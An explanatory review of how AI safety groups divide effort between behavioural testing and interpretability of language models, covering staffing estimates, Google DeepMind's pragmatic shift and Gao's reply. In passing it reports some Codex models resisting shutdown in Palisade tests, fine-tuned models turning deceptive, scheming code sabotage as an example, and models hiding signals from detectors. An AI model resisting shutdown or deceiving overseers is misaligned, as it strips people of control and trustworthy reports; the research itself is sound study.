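The two sides agree on more than their papers' titles suggest. Holtzman and Tan call the methods complementary and expect prompting to find anomalies that mechanistic work can then explain. Barez and colleagues recommend behavioural tests for screening and for deciding what to investigate. They concede that mechanistic explanations are often incomplete, that most circuit methods explain one token at a time, and that finding a mechanism doesn't guarantee control over it. An outside auditor may have no access to the model's activations.

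Researchers still disagree about how to verify that a model lacks a capability. Barez and colleagues say this requires mechanistic methods, because behavioural tests can only confirm that a model has a capability. But a long run of prompts without a failure also limits how common failures can be on prompts of that kind, although some other prompt might still bring the capability out. Current internal methods can't verify absence either, since they often miss mechanisms and can produce different circuits under different settings.

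## How have research groups divided their effort between the two?

The best available estimates of how many people work on language models' behaviour and how many on their internals come from the 2025 *Shallow review of technical AI safety*, compiled by Arb Research. Nobody appears to have published audited figures. The review divides the field into about 70 research areas, counts the year's papers in each and, for most of them, estimates the number of full-time researchers. The table lists the areas closest to the two kinds of evidence. Its second column is a rough classification that doesn't come from the review.

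| Research area | Main kind of evidence | Papers | Full-time researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse engineering | Internal | 33 | 100–200 |
| Sparse coding | Internal | 44 | 50–100 |
| Model values | Behavioural | 14 | About 30 |
| Model psychopathology | Behavioural | 9 | 5–20 |
| Emergent misalignment | Mostly behavioural | 17 | 10–50 |
| Capability evaluations | Behavioural | 34 | Over 100 |
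| Red-teaming | Behavioural | 57 | Over 100 |

Research on models' internals is several times larger than research on their behaviour, judging by counts of papers and researchers in four areas. Reverse engineering tries to recover the algorithm inside a network, and sparse coding covers tools such as sparse autoencoders. Together they had 77 papers and 150 to 300 researchers. Model psychopathology studies odd behaviour, such as when a model has learned "A is B" but can't work out that B is A. Model psychopathology and the study of model values together had 23 papers and 35 to 50 researchers.

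The comparison changes if it includes capability evaluations and red-teaming, in which researchers attack a model to see what it does. Those two areas had 91 papers and more than 200 researchers. Most evaluations measure what a model can do or how often it misbehaves, without trying to find the cause, so the narrower comparison is probably the better guide to research into why models behave as they do. But it overstates the amount of internal explanation, because many papers on sparse coding improve a tool and never use it to explain a particular answer.

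The estimates are also rough. The compilers spent about two hours on each area, and the top of many of their staffing ranges is at least twice the bottom. According to the review's *Methodology*, the same people and papers can appear in several areas, so the totals above may count some twice. The compilers searched for papers with "AI alignment", "AI safety" or "steerability" in the title or abstract, and for papers by about 120 safety researchers. That search probably missed many behavioural experiments by psychologists and social scientists, such as the anchoring and essay-writing studies described earlier.

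The counts don't show a trend either. The 2025 edition has about 800 links, up from about 300 in 2024, but the compilers estimate that the field grows by around 20% a year and say they also searched harder. The edition covers the year to 30 November 2025, so it can't show whether groups changed their priorities in 2026.

### Google DeepMind's change of direction

Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team has described in detail how and why it changed its mix of methods. In April 2024, its main goals were to scale sparse autoencoders to larger models and to do more basic research on them. The team hoped these tools would eventually make any activation readable, which would have made most other work on internals easier.

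In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), the Google DeepMind team says it had made "significant tactical errors" in that period. It had judged its autoencoders by how accurately they reconstructed activations from a small number of features. Newer designs scored better, but the team couldn't tell how useful the improvement was. A perfect reconstruction would have been extremely useful, but a slightly smaller error didn't let researchers do anything new.

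Results on practical tasks were clearer, and most were disappointing. The team had predicted that a classifier built from a few readable features would work better on unfamiliar data than an ordinary classifier. Team members Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues tested this on the detection of harmful intent in users' prompts. The autoencoders did worse than linear probes, which also take little compute to run. The team then gave basic research on autoencoders a lower priority. A separate study, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, likewise found that probes built on autoencoder features didn't consistently beat simpler methods under difficult conditions. Its researchers also doubt that reconstruction error is a good guide to performance on practical tasks.

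In these tests, the researchers already knew what they wanted to detect. When the question is already clear, the team now thinks researchers do better to build a dataset around it. The team still considers sparse autoencoders a powerful way to find things nobody thought to look for, such as features that distinguish the names a model knows facts about from those it doesn't. It cut back on autoencoders because their usefulness didn't seem to justify the field's level of investment in them.

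The team now starts most projects from a "proxy task", a measurable task on current models that should track progress on a safety problem. One example it gives is predicting which changes to a prompt will stop an unwanted behaviour. Karvonen and colleagues later ran a similar test, in which internal tools gave no improvement over the transcript alone. The team also asks researchers to try the simplest methods first, including prompting and reading the chain of thought, and to use complicated ones only if those fail. It still allows open-ended exploration, but tries to decide within two weeks whether a direction is working.

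Google DeepMind's shutdown experiments, described earlier, followed this order. Applying internal methods to a model as large as Gemini 2.5 Pro required a lot of resources, so the researchers read its chain of thought for hypotheses and tested them by editing the prompt. They stopped there because the edits worked. Google DeepMind says the team used to believe internal methods were inherently more rigorous, but no longer does.

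It also concludes that Gemini was "simply confused" by conflicting instructions. The chain of thought supports this, but the explanation may not apply to other models. In follow-up tests by Palisade, some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted shutdown even when the prompt gave shutdown absolute precedence. Palisade could only speculate about why, because it has no access to those models' internals.

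The team still uses internal methods alongside behavioural ones. Google DeepMind has recruited for a new subteam that uses model internals to make its products safer, and the main example in the December post is Anthropic's steering of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which intervenes on activations. The team has given up its aim of reverse-engineering a whole network. It now accepts any project that tries to understand a model or uses its internals, so a study that only edits prompts can count as interpretability.

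The team has also become more sceptical of research on toy models and very small language models. It thinks a study of GPT-2 Small can too easily describe quirks that larger models don't share, and it wants a stronger justification for such projects. The same doubt applies to much of the evidence that circuits are unstable, since several of those results come from GPT-2 Small.

In a companion post, Google DeepMind describes interpretability as good at qualitative insight but weak at complete or precise explanation. The team therefore prefers questions about single incidents. For example, if a model inserts a security flaw into important code, investigators need to know whether it was scheming or confused. They can answer that with an existence claim, without proving a prevalence claim about the model's general behaviour.

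The same interpretability team has also used language models to search the transcripts of Gemini 3 Pro's training for strange behaviour. The search found some awareness of being tested and expressions of frustration such as "My trust in reality is fading". This work relies on reading large amounts of output and needs no access to activations, but it isn't a behavioural experiment because nobody changed the inputs.

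### The case for ambitious interpretability

Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, replied a few days later by defending the goal that Google DeepMind's team had given up. In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, which he describes as his personal opinion, Gao compares behavioural testing to debugging a program by making it print messages. Each run yields a little information, and the programmer may need many runs to form a picture of the program, which can still be misleading. A proper debugger shows the program's internal state and often reveals at once that several of the programmer's assumptions were wrong.

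The analogy works best when two explanations predict the same outputs, as in Gao's example of a model that might be scheming. It describes current tools less well. A debugger reports a program's variables exactly, while an attribution graph comes from an approximate copy of the model, and two defensible circuit searches can return almost entirely different circuits. Gao is defending what the tools might become, and he accepts that full understanding may be impossible.

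He also argues that researchers who know why a safety method works have a better chance of predicting when it will fail on future models. A method that merely seems to work may stop working without warning when the technology changes, which is a reason to invest in understanding even if prompting solves today's problems faster.

As evidence of progress, Gao compares his team's circuits with one that researchers published in 2022 for the task with Mary and John. The 2022 circuit had over two dozen attention heads with 64 channels each, or more than 1,500 channels, and the researchers didn't try to explain the MLPs. Gao says his team can now explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons, and that a person can often understand such a circuit fully in a day.

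But the two circuits come from very different kinds of model. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained models in which most weights are zero, so that each neuron has only a few connections. They then pruned each model to isolate the part that performs a hand-crafted task. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* reports that bigger and sparser models could be more capable and still have simpler circuits. Some of the improvement therefore comes from building models that are easier to read. Gao guesses that the techniques can be extended to existing models, but says that this approach cannot scale to the most advanced ones. He notes that neurons picked at random from these models are much harder to interpret than those in the published circuits, so the circuits aren't representative of the models that contain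 them.

Gao and the Google DeepMind team agree that research needs a measure of success but disagree about which one. Google DeepMind wants to judge even ambitious work by its results on practical tasks. Gao would judge it by how much of the network's behaviour an explanation preserves. In one such test, researchers replace a feature's real activations with those its written explanation predicts, and check whether the model performs as well as before. According to Gao, every existing technique scores exactly zero on the strictest tests researchers have devised, so they use weaker ones for now. The field therefore has plenty of room to measure progress but is still far from its goal.

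A reader who commented on Gao's essay questioned whether the goal makes sense. Models absorb more detail from the world than one person could hold in mind. Answering even one question with certainty would require showing that nothing elsewhere in the network undermines the answer. The reader saw little difference between pragmatic research and ambitious research that settles for explanations that are more reliable but not certain.

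Another reader answered that the pragmatic approach can ultimately achieve less, because training a model against a warning signal rewards it for hiding whatever produces the signal, and a deeper understanding might be harder to evade. Both arguments are speculative, since nobody has a full explanation of a capable model to test them on.

The best-developed objection to the change itself came from the researcher Richard Ngo. In a comment on Google DeepMind's post, he argued that planning around impact and a payoff within ten years, rather than following curiosity, steers people away from important discoveries. Newton and Darwin could not have said in advance how their theories would change the world. Rohin Shah, of Google DeepMind, replied that the vast majority of progress comes from incremental work, and that many partial measures together can greatly reduce the risk from AI.

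The disagreement narrowed as the exchange went on. Ngo distinguished an engineering approach to making models safer from a scientific one, which might uncover something fundamental about intelligence and would let researchers know in advance that it would work. He thinks success by engineering alone would depend on luck, and that such work can also do harm. Shah considers the expected benefit of engineering work substantial. Neither position depends much on whether a particular tool works, so further experiments with sparse autoencoders wouldn't settle the disagreement.

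The December post concedes part of Ngo's point. Its authors think the most important insights may come from undirected research, and they would like some of the field to continue with it, though they disagree among themselves about how much to do. They think the next researcher to join should usually choose practical work, because curiosity-driven work already attracts more people than its results justify. They say they find it hard to tell whether ambitious reverse engineering is overcrowded. The review's figure of 100 to 200 researchers doesn't show whether it is, because the category includes people with both outlooks.

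*Balancing Rigor and Utility* broadly supports the change but warns that the harder researchers optimise for a measurable proxy task, the more it may drift from the real goal. Google DeepMind gives the example of a lie detector that catches only models that write "I should lie now". It could score perfectly on a test set and miss every deception that matters. The team's remedy is to keep looking for ways to do well on the task without achieving the goal, which depends on the researchers' judgement more than one might expect from the word "measurable".

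### How other groups combine the methods

Anthropic collects both kinds of evidence about the same models. Its researchers have built attribution graphs and activation-reading tools, and they also run automated behavioural audits, in which one model questions another and a third scores the transcripts. Samples in the Anthropic studies described earlier ranged from five transcripts for the internal descriptions to 100 scenarios for the largest set of tests on Sonnet 4.5, but these sample sizes don't show how Anthropic divides its staff or budget.

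The steering work came from Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic. Google DeepMind puts that team at five people and contrasts its approach with DeepMind's own. Lindsey's team starts from an interesting question or behaviour and tries features, probes, steering and prompts until someone understands what is going on. It uses objective tasks mainly to validate a finding at the end. One project began with the question "What is the Assistant?", meaning the character that a chatbot plays. After a month or two without a precise goal, the researchers found a direction in the activations that seemed to represent that character. They could then test whether holding the activation along that direction at a high value makes a model harder to manipulate.

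Google DeepMind's team thinks this freedom suits Lindsey's group because its members have good judgement and are often the first to look inside a new model, where there is a lot left to find. The freedom also makes the results harder for outsiders to assess. Readers of the Sonnet 4.5 work need to know how many directions the researchers tried, for the same reason that readers of a prompting study need to know what pilot studies came before it. Anthropic's system card provides part of this information by reporting the results for all 14 directions.

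Truthful AI, a non-profit research group, relies more on behavioural experiments. The review lists it under emergent misalignment, which researchers discovered through behavioural tests alone. They fine-tuned models on one narrow harmful task and found that the models also gave harmful advice and behaved deceptively in situations unrelated to the training. Internal methods have since provided a possible remedy. Members of Google DeepMind's team supervised a project that reduced the problem without changing the training data, by removing the parts of the activations that represented unwanted concepts during fine-tuning. The review also mentions the UK AI Security Institute mainly for behavioural work, as one of the groups behind capability evaluations.

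Goodfire, the interpretability company that replicated the "greater than" circuit, has committed itself to studying model internals. In *On Optimism for Interpretability*, it rejects the idea that AI has to be a black box and says it wants to engineer advanced systems that people can understand. In *Intentional Design*, it describes how it hopes to use interpretability to steer what a model learns during training. Behavioural experiments can show that a training run produced an unwanted habit, but Goodfire wants to intervene during the run. These are statements of purpose from a company that sells interpretability work, so they are better evidence of its priorities than of what the methods can do.

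### Have AI agents changed the balance of cost?

When researchers had to read every graph themselves, those who preferred prompting did so partly because it was cheaper. Agents have reduced that difference in cost. If a researcher's time costs $50 an hour, labelling a graph by hand costs $50 to $100, more than 80 times the highest price quoted earlier for labelling one automatically.

Producing a first hypothesis about a model's internals therefore now costs about as little as an automated behavioural investigation. But the investigation's price includes testing its explanation, and it is less clear how much it costs to produce and test an internal one.

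As attribution graphs become easier to generate, the simplest method to start with may also change. Google DeepMind says that researchers who already have transcoders and can easily generate attribution graphs should use them as a standard tool. The team's rule of starting with the simplest method therefore doesn't always put prompting first, because the order depends on what software researchers have.

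Both methods need a lot of computation when models reason at length. Google DeepMind notes that most internal techniques study a single pass through the network, which produces one token, whereas a chain of thought can contain thousands. The team has supervised work that treats each sentence as a step and measures the sentence's importance by resampling. Researchers have the model continue 100 times from just before the sentence and 100 times from just after it, then compare the final answers. Because the end of one sentence is the start of the next, a chain of 100 sentences has 101 starting points and needs 10,100 continuations, many of them long, so a behavioural analysis of a single answer can use more computing time than thousands of short prompts.

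Internal methods can be cheaper when a company has to monitor every conversation. A probe reuses activations that the model has already computed, so it adds very little computation, while having a second language model read each transcript adds far more. Google DeepMind suggests using probes as a first filter and investigating only the flagged cases further. An agent could then examine those cases with both counterfactual prompts and internal tools. The team expects such agents to be too expensive to run often but still cheaper than human investigators.

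Other plans would have agents repair a model as well as explain it. *Automated interp Research Agenda* (2026), a proposal from the University of Oxford, describes an agent that receives a correction from an expert, such as a doctor who notices a faulty assumption. The agent would look for the components responsible for the error, compare several ways of editing them and make the least damaging change permanent. That would require internal access, because editing a prompt doesn't change the model. As a research plan, the proposal doesn't yet provide evidence about cost or reliability.

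Comparing prices is not enough, because an agent may be better at using one kind of evidence than the other. In AuditBench, a helper model that wrote better prompts improved the agent's results more than internal tools did, and the agent sometimes ignored useful features that a tool had found. A fairer test would give the same agent a fixed budget for each method, have it explain the same behaviours, and count the explanations that correctly predict the results of new experiments.
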